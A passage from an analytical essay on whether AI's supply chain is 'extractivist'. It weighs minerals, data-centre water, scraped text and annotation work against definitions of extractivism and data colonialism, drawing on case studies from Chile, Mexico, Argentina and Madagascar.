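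Marxism was not the only route to the wider concept. In *Investigar con cuidado*, Sebastiani and Álvarez Veinguer (2024) trace "epistemic extractivism", the taking of knowledge, to Leanne Betasamosake Simpson, a Mississauga Nishnaabeg thinker from Canada. In 2012 she described how outsiders take whatever Indigenous ideas they like and absorb them, with no interest in a conversation. Twenty years earlier, the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji had compared African scholarship with the export of raw materials, because Africa supplied the data and Western research centres turned it into theory. Critics of AI now make a very similar argument. Sebastiani and Álvarez Veinguer support this use of the word, though they also call it fashionable and perhaps overused.

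In *Extractivismo, neoextractivismo y despojo extraheccionista*, Castañeda Olvera (2024) takes a position in between. He describes extractivism as a scheme of power that has shaped the Global South since colonisation, but he reserves the word for natural resources, which excludes the practices of companies such as Facebook.

Riofrancos has a different worry. Borrowing a term from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, she says that such a flexible concept can lead to an "acceleration" of analysis. Presumably she means that somebody who can call anything extraction may reach the verdict before finding out who took what from whom. She doesn't want to halt the widening, though. She regards "green extractivism", a recent phrase for things like lithium mining for electric cars, as proof that the concept is still productive. (Lithium is a natural resource, so Gudynas could accept that example too.)

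### Five inputs to AI

One way to avoid a hasty judgment is to test each of AI's inputs against the strict definition. To meet it, an input must be a natural resource extracted in large volume or at high intensity, with at least half of it exported raw or barely processed.

| Input | Natural resource? | High volume or intensity? | Half or more exported, barely processed? | Strict sense | Expanded sense |
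|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium brine, Argentina | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Cobalt ore, DR Congo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A data centre's water | Yes | At some sites | No | No | Arguable |
| Scraped text | No | High volume | Often | No | Yes |
| An hour of data work | No | Does not apply | Exported, but as a processed product | No | Sometimes |

Companies pump lithium brine, a salty water, from under the salt flats of the high Andes. If a brine is 0.1% lithium by weight, a company has to pump at least 1,000 tonnes of it for each tonne of the metal, which is a large volume by Gudynas's way of counting. It is less clear whether the brine meets his export condition. Tubaro calls Argentina's lithium exports largely raw, but producers usually turn the brine into lithium carbonate, a white powder, at a chemical plant before they ship it. The powder is still closer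 to copper concentrate than to copper wire, because the steps that turn it into a battery happen abroad. Brine from a Chinese salt lake would not meet the export condition if China's own battery makers used it, however much damage the pumping did.

Cobalt ore is the clearest case, since the Democratic Republic of Congo exports most of it after only early processing. This is true whether a large company or a miner with a shovel digs it up.

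Water used in a data centre evaporates on site or leaves as wastewater, and neither is an export. Gudynas's own grid lists irrigation water as a high-volume local use, which falls outside extractivism.

Scraped text is not a natural resource, because people wrote it, but it otherwise fits the natural-resource definition of extractivism surprisingly well. The volume is enormous, the copies often cross borders, and the developer does nearly all the processing after they arrive. Sebastiani and Álvarez Veinguer suggest how to adapt the export condition to knowledge. In their view, knowledge is exported when it crosses from one social world to another, even within a country, and processing consists of taking ideas out of their context and repackaging them under somebody else's name. On this reading, an American company that scrapes an American forum is exporting. They also note that knowledge,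 unlike most of what is mined, is inexhaustible. Text therefore fits poorly with the 2022 definition of extractivism, which includes depletion as a characteristic. It best fits Mezzadra and Neilson's account, since no AI company organised the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia.

Data work isn't a natural resource, and what the worker sends abroad isn't raw. Somebody in Madagascar who outlines pedestrians in French traffic footage receives the raw material from France and sends back a processed product. This is the reverse of exporting ore and much more like sewing imported cloth in a garment factory, which can also pay badly. Even Gago and Mezzadra's expanded sense of extraction covers only some of this work. They would presumably have to agree that an annotator with shifts and a supervisor is hired and directed like a factory worker. A freelancer who takes tasks from a website fits their idea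 better, because the website profits from a room, a computer and an education that it did nothing to provide.

### A data centre that serves foreigners

The table counts a data centre's water as a local use. But a data centre in a dry part of Chile might mostly process questions from people in other countries, in which case water used in Chile would support a service used abroad.

There is a good case for calling this extractivism. Foreign demand sets the scale of the activity, which was Gudynas's reason for including an export condition. The machinery comes from abroad, as it does at many mines. A soy plantation also loses most of its water to the local air and exports only the beans. Gudynas said in an interview in Pléyade that even mass tourism is extractivism, although tourists do not take the natural resource away with them. Domínguez Martín groups tourism with plantations and shrimp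 farms as businesses that have to transform a place before they can take anything from it.

The case for calling AI extractivist fails because AI involves so much processing. Soybeans are exported much as they came off the plant, while a chatbot's answer is produced by some of the most elaborate machinery in the world. García Linera's fertiliser plants were also supposed to turn a local resource, Bolivian gas, into something more valuable, and he meant them as a way out of extractivism. The comparison with mass tourism doesn't help the case, because tourists pay for the beach itself, more or less as it is, but chatbot users aren't paying for a Chilean river. Readers who find that distinction weak could also conclude that Gudynas shouldn't count mass tourism as extractivism.

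The 50% threshold would be awkward to apply in any case. The operator would have to publish where its users are. A data centre whose share of foreign requests rose from 40% to 60% would become extractivist even if it used no more water. Training is even harder to classify, because people all over the world may use the resulting model.

Critics can still use Gudynas's idea of spillover effects if a government weakens its water rules for everybody in order to attract data centres.

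In the strict sense, extractivism in the AI supply chain occurs only at mines in countries that export most of what they dig up after little processing. Congolese cobalt qualifies, Argentine lithium probably does, and copper or tantalum exported in the same way would too. Chipmaking, data centres and data work do not qualify. The expanded sense adds the text, images and conversations that companies collect, along with some platform work. It covers salaried annotators and chip factories only if any profit counts as extraction. Annotators usually complain about pay, and novelists about the use of their work without permission. Gudynas's remedy for mining, which is to dig less and supply the home market, would help neither group.

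## The case that AI extracts data from the people who produce it

Gudynas's definition leaves out data, but other critics argue that technology companies take data much as mining companies take ore. They call this data extractivism.

Suppose a woman goes running with a fitness watch. The watch turns her run into data, a list of positions, times and heartbeats that nobody would have had thirty years ago. The company that sold the watch treats this data as a free raw material. She agreed to this when she set up the watch, by accepting terms she could not change and probably did not read. The company adds her run to millions of others and uses the collection to sell advertising, design products or train software. She can look up her own runs, but the money comes from the collection, which only the company can use.

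Hardly anybody disputes that companies record people's lives and profit from the records. The critics' case depends on what happens in between, starting with the industry's idea that the data is free. In 2014 the German manufacturer Siemens made a video about living in "a universe of data", and business writers like to call data the new oil. In January 2019, a day after France fined it $57 million over privacy, Google announced that data was more like sunlight, a more convenient comparison because oil usually has an owner. The Transnational Institute's *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud* (2023) attributes the line to Google's chief financial officer.

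### Five versions of the argument

Critics who agree on this outline disagree about what is wrong. Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics who helped to popularise the phrase "data extractivism", is mainly concerned with who owns the data. In *Digital Technologies And The Future Of Data Capitalism* (2015), he calls digital technology "both our best hope and our worst enemy" and doubts that anyone can tackle climate change or disease without it. In *After the Facebook scandal*, a 2018 *Guardian* column, he proposes that states and cities create social rights to data. They would keep data sets in pools with different conditions of access, and fund socially useful projects that have little commercial future.

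Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi's *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession* (2016) applies Harvey's idea to the unequal relation between the people who produce data and the companies that capture it. Pieper's *Is data material?* (2025) explains their reasoning. Turning someone's run into numbers strips away everything particular about it, so a company can add it to other people's runs. One record is worth almost nothing, but a hundred million are worth a great deal, so only organisations with a lot of money can profit. Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi meant "data colonialism" as a metaphor.

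In *When data is capital* (2019), Sadowski argues that data is a form of capital rather than a product that companies collect to sell. He compares it to social connections, which a well-connected person can often turn into money. Companies therefore accumulate data for its own sake, often with no use in mind. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2017 that large companies sometimes launch a product to collect data, then make money from that data through a different product. Sadowski calls it extraction when companies take data with little regard for consent or compensation.

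According to Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, a 2019 article by Paola Ricaurte, a media scholar in Mexico, traces what she calls epistemic violence, meaning harm to people as knowers, from the colonial conquests to present-day data practices. She pays particular attention to women, Indigenous peoples and ethnic groups. An app that sorts a community's land by categories invented in California would be a small example of this harm.

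Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego make the largest claim. In their book *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they say there is "nothing metaphorical" about data colonialism. They argue that colonial powers seized land, resources and labour, and that industrial capitalism grew out of the proceeds. In their view, companies are now seizing human life itself, in the form of data, and this will prepare the way for another stage of capitalism. They think both kinds of colonialism serve the same function, acquiring resources on a huge scale, though Mejias told the Indian organisation IT for Change that they were not making a one-to-one comparison. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they admit that the coming stage of capitalism is "still undefined", so this part of their thesis is a forecast that nobody can check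 yet.

These writers would disagree about an AI company that asked every member of an internet forum for permission to train a model on their posts, and paid them. By Sadowski's definition, that would not be extraction. Morozov could still object that a private company controlled the result. Couldry and Mejias oppose paying people for their data because they think payment makes the collecting look legitimate. They also consider consent irrelevant, because they think constant monitoring damages people's freedom to develop as persons even if they agree to it. Sadowski's position therefore supports a novelist who wants a fee from OpenAI more than Couldry and Mejias's does, though they use the strongest language.

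### Terms of service and the Requerimiento

In 1513 the Spanish crown adopted the *Requerimiento* ("demand"), a text for conquistadors to read aloud to people whose land they were about to take. It told them, in Spanish, which they did not understand, to accept the authority of the Church and the crown or face war and enslavement. *Colonised by data* (Pirogan, 2019) describes a November 2018 lecture in which Couldry compared this with terms of service. People who join a platform also accept a text they haven't understood, and with it a relationship they can't see clearly.

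The comparison works well for the purpose of the two texts. Neither informs people well, but each gives the stronger side a record of agreement to cite later, and neither leaves room for a counter-offer. The comparison works poorly for the consequences of refusal. People who refused the Spaniards could be killed, whereas people who refuse an app usually lose some convenience, and occasionally a job or contact with relatives. Couldry grants that nobody threatens users with violence, but says companies don't need it because capitalism has already organised society around transactions that people feel they have to join.

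Users can also vote for governments that change the terms. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, calls the protection of personal data a fundamental right. Couldry and Mejias welcome it as a symbolic challenge but complain that it relies on consent and leaves data collection itself in place.

The comparison has a further problem with generative AI, because many of the people whose data was used never saw any terms. ChatGPT's users did, but nobody asked the bloggers whose pages crawlers copied. Couldry and Mejias draw a better parallel from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended colonial conquest. Schmitt wrote in 1950 that the conquerors had seized land outside any existing law, and that a new legal order then grew up around the seizure. AI developers similarly copied much of the public web first, and courts and legislatures are still deciding whether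 this was legal. But copyright law predates the crawlers, so a judge can rule against a developer under existing law, whereas no court in the Americas could have ruled against Spain.

### From profiles to training data

Most of these arguments are older than ChatGPT and were aimed mainly at profiling, in which companies record what people do to predict and influence what they do next. Pieper thinks critics of AI inherited their focus on data from the earlier debate about "big data". He counted titles in the journal *Big Data & Society* and found none with "artificial intelligence" before 2017 and 22 between 2017 and 2023.

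A company that trains a language model mostly wants the sentences forum members write and has little interest in the members themselves. Couldry and Mejias's worry about monitoring therefore applies to the records a chatbot company keeps of its users' conversations, but hardly to its copy of a recipe that somebody published in 2009. The economic arguments apply much better. Sadowski's account of companies that store data without knowing why fits the platforms that kept years of posts and later found that they could be used as training material. Thatcher and his co-authors' point about scale fits too, because no single post matters to a developer that has trillions of words, so no single author has any bargaining power.

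The closest match with colonial history is the taking of Indigenous knowledge. Lehuedé (2024), in *The Double Helix of Data Extraction*, recalls that early modern European botanists relied on what Indigenous and Black people knew about plants, often obtained by coercion, and that Europe grew richer on the resulting drugs. He sees something similar today where pharmaceutical companies collect genetic data from Peru's high forest, which Indigenous communities have looked after. The people who told the botanists about a plant still knew about it afterwards. Colonial powers therefore took some things by copying them, and anyone who thinks that copying can't be colonial because the original stays put has to explain this case. (What copying costs the people copied is a separate question.)

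### Hao's objection to "data rich"

Politicians and companies sometimes describe poor countries as "data rich", as a compliment and a suggestion about how to develop. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, argues against the phrase in *Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), an interview published before that year's AI summit in India. She says that governments without capital offer their data, minerals and workers to get a seat at the table. She sympathises, since colonialism is one reason they have so little else to offer, but she thinks they are giving richer countries more power over them.

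Her best example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy nearly wiped out, but too few fluent speakers with the time to transcribe them. The station built its own speech recognition tool, consulted the community throughout and decided never to give the recordings to large technology companies. Its leaders, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, say that colonisers took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and that companies are now doing the same with Māori data.

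This argument resembles Prebisch's complaint about countries that export raw materials and import manufactured goods. But a country that licenses its speech recordings to a foreign company can keep using them, whereas it can't keep using copper it has exported. It does give up bargaining power, which depends on scarcity. Recordings of te reo Māori are valuable to a developer because so few exist. If this is right, the countries with the most bargaining power are those whose data are hard to get elsewhere, so calling a country "data rich" is bad advice as well as dubious praise.

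Keeping companies out has drawbacks too. *Colonialismo digital* (García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2026) cites a finding that in 2024 Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant worked in none of Africa's roughly two thousand languages. For speakers of those languages, the problem was too little interest from the companies. Hao argues that communities should build their own tools, as African researchers do in the Masakhane network, and that countries other than the United States and China should stop trying to copy Silicon Valley's very large models. That is convincing for transcribing one language, where the community holds the recordings and knows what it wants, but less so for a general assistant that drafts letters, writes code and explains a diagnosis. Small specialised models don't replace such an assistant, and people in those countries will probably use the foreign one anyway.

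### Is it really colonialism?

The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord agree that companies exploit people through data, but they don't consider the methods colonialist, because the companies don't use brutal physical violence. They think "data extractivism" accurately describes the process. Couldry and Mejias reply that violence was only one of colonialism's methods, and that others, including law and the "scientific" collection of data, replaced it as colonial rule became established. In their view, something is colonial when a few people claim to be entitled to the world's resources and invent a universal reason to justify the claim.

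Their reply shows that colonial rule could continue without daily violence, but not that it could begin without violence. The administrator's paperwork worked because soldiers had come first, which was not true of Facebook. Couldry's explanation that capitalism makes force unnecessary also makes it harder to say what "colonialism" adds to "capitalism".

Critics also object that the theory of data colonialism puts race second, although race decided whom colonial powers could enslave. Couldry and Mejias hold that data colonialism can happen wherever there is human life, so it covers a banker in London as well as a refugee whose fingerprints an aid agency stores, although they expect the effects to be worst where colonialism left its mark. The sociologist Antonio Casilli complained in 2017 that loose comparisons of this kind were both too bold and too bland, because they borrow the shock of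 a terrible history but offer only vague equivalences. Even Crawford worried that talk of data colonialism could "occlude" historical colonialism. Couldry and Mejias answer that colonisers set out to get rich and used racism to justify it, so a theory that starts from the seizure of wealth can also account for racism. This is a reasonable view of where racism came from, but it still puts race second.

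A more sympathetic objection comes from decolonial scholars in the tradition of the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. He used "coloniality" to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, above all Europe's habit of treating its own way of knowing as universal. The objection is that Couldry and Mejias use Quijano's language as a motif but write mainly about the taking of resources, so a reader could accept their whole argument and ask only for a stricter privacy law.

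They do answer this in their 2019 article, which attacks the belief that collecting ever more data is the only path to knowledge, calling it a "cognitive injustice". But that passage comes near the end, after a long argument about appropriation, so the objection seems right about the emphasis. The emphasis matters for AI because a developer could license every word it used and pay every author, and its model might still answer a question about who owns a forest as a European lawyer would. Explaining what is wrong with that requires a theory about knowledge rather than one about taking.

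The last objection is that data is made rather than found. Those who talk of extraction accept this. Sadowski says that "data mining" should be called data manufacturing, and Couldry and Mejias say that data is unlike oil because it would not exist if companies had not first reorganised daily life to produce it. This is awkward for them, because if a watch company made the record of a run, it is hard to say that the company took the record from the runner.

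Pieper defends the comparison by arguing that nature doesn't come sorted into resources either. A mountain becomes a copper deposit when people decide that the copper matters and the rest is waste. A person becomes a source of data in much the same way, when somebody reduces them to their useful properties and ignores everything else. Recording is also a material process, because it takes minerals, electricity and hours of people's lives. This fairly describes what mining and recording have in common, but the copper is in the mountain whatever anybody decides, whereas a heartbeat leaves no record unless a device measures it. That objection is much weaker for generative AI, because a novelist finishes the book before any crawler reaches it.

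### Three uses of "digital colonialism"

Some of these quarrels are about words. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo searched ten databases in spring 2025 for the phrase "digital colonialism", got 1,175 results and kept 51 texts that dealt with it seriously. (They left the phrase "data colonialism" out of the search, but several of the texts are about it.) They sorted the texts by who dominates whom, and proposed a name for each use:

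| Use | Who dominates | Who is dominated | Proposed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical | Technology companies | Their users | Data extractivism |
| Sequential | Technology companies | States and institutions | Digital coloniality |
| Continuous | Former colonial or other dominant powers | Countries with a colonial past | Digital colonialism |

Writers who use the phrase as a metaphor say that companies take data as empires took land. Those who use it in the sequential sense say that colonialism has entered a new stage with new rulers, so that even Spain, once an empire, can become a digital colony. Those who use it in the continuous sense say that the old domination goes on by digital means. Michael Kwet, for example, compares American technology companies in South Africa with colonial road and railway projects. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo would use the word "colonialism"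 only for this last group.

The proposal to call the metaphorical use "data extractivism" is sensible, since readers can reasonably expect "colonialism" to mean that one country is colonizing another. The review's classification of existing work is less reliable. It cites a 2019 article by Couldry and Mejias as an example of the metaphorical use, although the two insisted that same year that they did not mean the term metaphorically. Their thesis describes new rulers and a territory that includes rich countries, so it fits the sequential use much better. The new name isn't neutral. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo cite Gudynas in support of "data extractivism", although he opposes widening the term "extractivism" in this way.

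### Researchers who extract

Researchers based in richer countries led 36 of the 51 texts. Lehuedé, who grew up in Santiago, asks whether such research can itself be extractive. For his doctorate at the London School of Economics, he studied the observatories in Chile's Atacama Desert, which were producing about 16.5 petabytes of data a year by 2021. He interviewed 34 people in 2018 and 2019, including activists of the Lickan Antay, the Indigenous people of the area. One activist described ALMA, a large radio telescope on a mountain sacred to the Lickan Antay, as a superficial kind of extractivism that takes knowledge from the territory and gives nothing back.

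Lehuedé came to think that the description also applied to him. He had planned to use his interviews with the activists as background, and only later saw that they had their own ideas about how to govern data. His thesis, written in academic English and held in a London repository, helps his career and his university's reputation more than it helps the activists. He calls this a "double helix", in which an observatory or a company takes the data and a researcher then takes local people's criticism of it. The Bolivian thinker Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui had already accused well-known decolonial academics of much the same thing.

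If an interview that somebody freely gives to a student can be extraction, the word now covers almost any exchange in which one side gains more. Lehuedé does distinguish such interviews from larger-scale extraction, and he doesn't conclude that research is wrong. He recommends that researchers examine their own position and design projects with the people they study, though he admits that self-examination won't solve the problem. His most useful evidence is about the choice of subject. The activists told him that neither astronomy nor its data was among their main concerns. They were focused on opposing the lithium mines, which had been expanding since about 2015 while the rivers and meadows around them dried out.

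## The case that AI's whole supply chain is extractive

The Lickan Antay activists whom Lehuedé interviewed cared more about lithium than about data. Kate Crawford and several other critics think the two should be studied together, because AI companies obtain minerals, water, labour and data on similarly unequal terms, and anyone who studies only one of these inputs misses the pattern. Most of these critics have made the case by following a single product's supply chain or by visiting the places where it ends.

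### Following the chain

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018), a large diagram with an essay, traces what is needed for a woman to ask an Amazon Echo smart speaker to turn on her hall lights. It follows the supply chain from lithium and cobalt mines through smelters, factories, container ships and Amazon's servers to the dump where the speaker ends up. Crawford and Joler find three extractive processes, which take materials, labour and data, and they borrow the word "extractivism" from Mezzadra and Neilson. The woman is a customer, but her recorded requests are also training material. When she rephrases a question that the speaker misheard, she helps to correct the system without pay.

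They also adapt a mechanism from Marx. At each step, workers turn a resource into a product, an owner keeps part of the value, and the product becomes the resource for the next step. Ore becomes metal, metal becomes a component, and components become a speaker. But this describes an electric kettle just as well. It also leaves out the data, because the woman in the hall who supplies it has no employer.

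"Anatomy of an AI System" compares a child cobalt miner earning a dollar a day with Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, who made $275 million a day in early 2018. The miner would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos made in one day. But the Bezos figure comes from an index of billionaires' wealth, so it largely reflects Amazon's share price and is weak evidence of who profits from an Amazon Echo speaker. The paper's evidence on supply-chain secrecy is better. Intel needed more than four years to establish that its processors contained no Congolese tantalum, so an outsider has little chance of tracing where the metal in a particular chip came from.

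Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021), based on five years of fieldwork, extended the argument from one device to the whole industry. In the 2026 conversation published by Harvard Design Magazine, she said that the three kinds of extraction had not changed but that she could not have imagined how fast they would grow. She put spending on data-centre infrastructure at $450 billion in 2025, with $680 billion projected for 2026.

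She also said that data centres have recently become less permanent. Companies now put servers in tents and abandoned warehouses and bring in generators on trucks. She compares the industry to hermit crabs, which move to a bigger shell and leave the old one behind. Her broadest claim, that everything people contribute to AI systems is unpaid labour, seems too strong. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe gets a recipe in return, and if typing the question counts as labour, then data and labour are no longer separate things that companies extract.

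The Echo is also a dated example, because most people now reach AI through a phone or computer they already own. Muldoon and colleagues drew a new map with ChatGPT as the example, and divided the chain into four "spheres":

| Sphere | What it includes | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Minerals, chips, software, data centres | Nvidia chips made by TSMC; a Microsoft supercomputer in Iowa |
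| Preparation | Datasets, model design, data work | Web pages, books, over a million hours of transcribed YouTube video; Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text |
| Deployment | Access for the public and for businesses | Subscriptions and metered use; other firms build products on top |
| E-waste | Discarded hardware | Old servers that go to recycling or landfill |

The spheres overlap and repeat, since developers keep refining a model and replacing its chips after its release. Mapping the supply chain is difficult because firms keep their suppliers secret. Nvidia does publish a conflict minerals report, which lists 259 companies that supplied it with tantalum, tin and gold. But journalists had to trace the annotation firm Sama's contract with Meta, which neither company had advertised.

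Not every supplier on the map is weaker than the companies it supplies. Nvidia's software, CUDA, ties customers to its chips, and those customers include some of the richest companies in the world. OpenAI wrote a free alternative called Triton, and Meta, Microsoft and Google backed it because they depend on Nvidia too.

Muldoon and colleagues see a political opportunity in these bottlenecks. Regulators can watch three or four firms more easily than thousands, and a strike at a firm that everybody depends on can have a large effect. Muldoon and colleagues hope for alliances between Indigenous communities, annotators, writers and software engineers. Gago and Mezzadra hoped for something similar when they widened the concept of extractivism to include the indebted suburbs of Buenos Aires. So far, as Muldoon and colleagues admit, there are few such alliances, and most consist of one group declaring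 support for another.

### Querétaro

Valdivia (2024) visited places along AI's supply chain for *The supply chain capitalism of AI*, since a map can connect places without showing what happens in them. The phrase "supply chain capitalism" comes from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who used it in 2009 for chains such as Nike's and Walmart's, where the chain as a whole disciplines legally independent firms. A brand can press a factory to cut costs without employing anybody who works there. Valdivia applies the idea to AI, where hourly pay differs by a factor of more than thirty among miners, annotators and engineers.

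She spent three months in Mexico, interviewed 16 people and concentrated on the state of Querétaro, which had ten data centres and plans for 18 more. In October 2023 she came across protesters in front of the city hall who had walked for five days from Maconí, an Indigenous community in the mountains about 150 kilometres away. In 2006 the state government had proposed to take water from their springs in return for better infrastructure and drinking water, and the community signed. The government then built a 123-kilometre aqueduct that carries almost 50 million cubic metres a year to the city and its industrial parks. Seventeen years later the springs were drying up and the promised drinking water had not arrived. One man described a four-hour trip each day to fetch ten or twenty litres.

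This is a serious injustice, and the data centres stand in the area that benefits from it. But the evidence that AI caused it is weak. The agreement is older than any of the AI products that Valdivia discusses, and car and aerospace factories had already made the region industrial. Industry's share of the state's water use rose from 4% in 2003 to 40% in 2018, according to a local water group, before the boom in generative AI. The man who described the walk blamed drought and a mine.

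Valdivia could not find out how much water the data centres use, so their share is unknown. Local newspapers reported that Microsoft planned three data centres in the state with a combined demand of 49.5 megawatts. If they ran at full power all year and evaporated 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, a commonly cited industry average, they would use roughly 0.8 million cubic metres, or under 2% of what the aqueduct carries. The other planned sites would add to this, and even a small share matters to people without tap water. The secrecy is also a fair complaint in itself, because the community can't argue about a figure that nobody will disclose.

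Supply chain capitalism doesn't explain the Maconí case very well. Tsing's idea describes a lead firm disciplining its subcontractors, but a state government took Maconí's water, and no AI company had a contract with the village. Gudynas's account of governments that reorganise a territory to suit investors fits better, although the aqueduct does not export anything.

### Argentina and Madagascar

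Valdivia followed one input to one region. Tubaro looked for countries that supply both minerals and data work, to see whether the two kinds of harm have the same source. Her study is a conceptual analysis of published research, trade statistics and government documents. It includes no new measurements, though she draws on years of fieldwork with data workers.

Tubaro's first case is Argentina's trade with the United States. Argentina is the second-largest exporter of lithium to the United States and has about a fifth of the world's known lithium resources. It had 28 social conflicts over mining in 2022, fewer than Chile or Mexico and more than Brazil. American platforms give its data workers no sick pay or pension, but many get both from a main job. Tubaro concludes that the platforms are free-riding on Argentine employers. Some workers also change their dollars on informal markets, which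 may cost the state tax revenue.

Madagascar exports both minerals and data work. The Ambatovy mine, one of the largest of its type, produces nickel and cobalt and belongs to a joint venture between a Japanese and a South Korean company. In 2023 Japan and South Korea bought about two thirds of Madagascar's nickel exports and almost half of its cobalt exports. Most of the data work is for clients in France, the former colonial power. These clients keep control of production or give the middle-management jobs to contractors in North Africa, so Madagascan annotators have little chance of promotion. Parents who house their underpaid adult children in effect subsidize the work, as annotators' main employers do in Argentina.

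The most telling figures in the study concern value capture. Mining made up 32.2% of Madagascar's exports in 2021 but only 4.8% of its GDP and 1.07% of government revenue. An industry that supplies a third of a country's exports and a hundredth of its public money is what the Latin American critics had in mind when they wrote about enclaves. (The figures are for one year and cover all mining, so they say nothing about AI in particular.)

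Tubaro argues that trade patterns inherited from earlier waves of globalisation, together with political crises and poverty, make both a country's minerals and its educated workers available cheaply. Buyers then pay less than the full cost, and families, local employers or people living near mines cover the rest.

The Madagascar case supports this reading, but it doesn't put AI at the centre. The minerals and the annotations go to different countries and industries, and their main connection is that Madagascar is poor. In Argentina, the mineral half of the argument is doubtful for another reason. Valdivia says in a note that lithium is not a key element of AI's supply chain, despite what Crawford and others have written. That may be too dismissive, since data centres' back-up batteries and the phones on which people use chatbots contain lithium. But Tubaro does not estimate how much of the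 lithium or nickel ends up in anything connected with AI, so her cases show what an AI supply chain might do to a country more than what it has done.

The label "bad labour" also doesn't fit the Argentine data workers well. They do this work as a second job, and they stay in it longer than workers in neighbouring countries. It may be a sensible choice even if it is poorly protected, because it pays in hard currency.

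### Can anyone measure it?

Tubaro thinks "extraction", as Crawford uses it, is a generic metaphor that is hard to apply to particular cases. She proposes the footprint as a remedy. Ecologists invented it in the 1990s to add up the land a population needs to supply its consumption and absorb its waste. Others later devised footprints for carbon, water and materials, and then for labour. A "bad labour" footprint counts the child labour, forced labour, occupational illness and insecure work that go into what a country consumes. Researchers who calculated one in 2014 found that over half of the bad labour behind rich regions' consumption was done in poorer regions.

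Tubaro combines the material and labour versions into a "dual footprint" and gives two reasons why it would help people who study extractivism. The footprint ties each harm to a particular place and stage of the chain, which a general theory of extraction does not. It also applies to any kind of job, including that of the salaried annotators whom Gago and Mezzadra's idea of extraction leaves out, because it is about who bears the costs that the wage doesn't cover.

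This footprint contains no numbers because official statistics don't separate AI or data work from other industries. Tubaro instead describes the flows in words and calls the result a pilot. But footprints became popular because they gave one figure that people could compare across countries and years. Without that figure, Tubaro's version is a useful checklist for case studies. To start collecting data, she suggests asking developers to report how many data workers they used, where, on what instructions and at what pay, alongside their emissions.

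In *Extractive AI*, Mél Hogan and Théo Lepage-Richer argue that this kind of remedy misses the point because AI's extractivism is "not an accounting problem". They list what engineers usually recommend, such as reporting emissions, using smaller datasets and training when electricity demand is low. These measures leave out damage that is hard to count or happens far away, and they don't address why companies build so much. They also point to business ties, such as Google's partnership with the oil company Aramco to bring its cloud service to Saudi Arabia. (The essay's web page is dated October 2021, but the essay cites articles from 2023 and 2024 and, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Charting the Course* (2024), belongs to a series that was new in June 2024, so it almost certainly dates from 2024.)

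The best argument for Hogan and Lepage-Richer's position is that AI's total electricity use can grow even as its efficiency improves. If engineers halve the electricity each answer needs and people then ask for four times as many answers, total use doubles. Hogan and Lepage-Richer are right that somebody has to ask about the total and about who decides what it should be.

But a total is also a number, and they use many other numbers, including the 700,000 litres of water that reportedly went into training GPT-3. Nobody could test their strongest claim, that every AI model intensifies extractivism wherever anyone uses it, without measuring something. The claim is also unlikely to be true of every model, since a small one that runs on an old laptop, or helps a water company find leaks, might well save more resources than it uses. Tubaro's suggestion that developers describe in words whatever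 they can't calculate would answer much of the objection.

### Companies as empires

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) compares OpenAI and its rivals with the European colonial empires in four respects. In Hao's account, the companies claim resources that belong to other people, including writers' work and scarce water (though the book badly misstates one data centre's water use). They exploit labour. They control the production of knowledge, because they employ or fund so many of the scientists who could criticise them. And they justify all this with a mission to bring progress to everyone before a more dangerous rival gets there first. Hao grants that the companies do not use the open violence of the old empires.

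Hao adds the last two points to the argument about supply chains. She argues that the companies need so much data, land and so many workers and chips because they decided to improve AI mainly by making it bigger. She thinks other approaches were available and still are. At a talk with the writer Naomi Klein in March 2026, she called the way people develop technology "fundamentally broken" but said that people can fix it, according to the Centre for Climate Justice's *AI and the Future of Extractive Politics* (2026). *Notes* (cambium, 2026), a blog post by an audience member, records the related point that the belief in exponential scale resembles a religion.

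A decision to scale up would explain why demand for every input rose at once, but not why some suppliers get so little. A carmaker that doubles its output needs more steel, electricity and workers, whether or not it pays them properly.

Governments also complicate the comparison with empire. In the same 2026 conversation, Crawford described a leaked American proposal under which anybody abroad with 1,000 American AI chips would need a licence. Anybody with more than 100,000 would need an agreement with the government, and American inspectors could visit anybody with more than 200,000. She called this a different type of digital colonialism. If so, the imperial power in her example is the United States, and the rule would restrict Nvidia's sales as well as its customers. Colonial trading companies also operated under a state's licence, so Hao could reply that corporate and state power go together.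 But then much of the power she describes belongs to governments, which voters can change.

### What the stages would need to have in common

For the supply-chain argument to hold, the reason annotators earn so little must also be the reason novelists get no fee and villages lose their water. Showing that all three groups lose out from AI isn't enough, because similar losses can have different causes, as when earthquakes, floods and fires destroy houses. If the cause were the same, a remedy for one group should help the others too.

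One candidate for this common cause is control. *Embedding extraction*, by imperfectnotes, quotes Ye and colleagues, who define extractivism as an "operational centre" exerting monopolistic control over many resources, whatever their type. If that is right, suppliers should do better the harder they are to replace. This fits much of the AI industry. Annotation firms compete for contracts, and a developer can easily do without any one blogger, but large publishers have negotiated fees, and Nvidia and ASML have become enormously valuable. By this test chipmaking isn't extractive, which most people would accept.

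Control explains the mines much less well. AI companies do not run the cobalt trade, and makers of phones and electric cars also buy cobalt. The Democratic Republic of Congo dominates cobalt mining and ought to have great bargaining power, but this does little for people living beside the mines. Nobody buys anything from them, so they are not suppliers, and neither are people who breathe the exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines.

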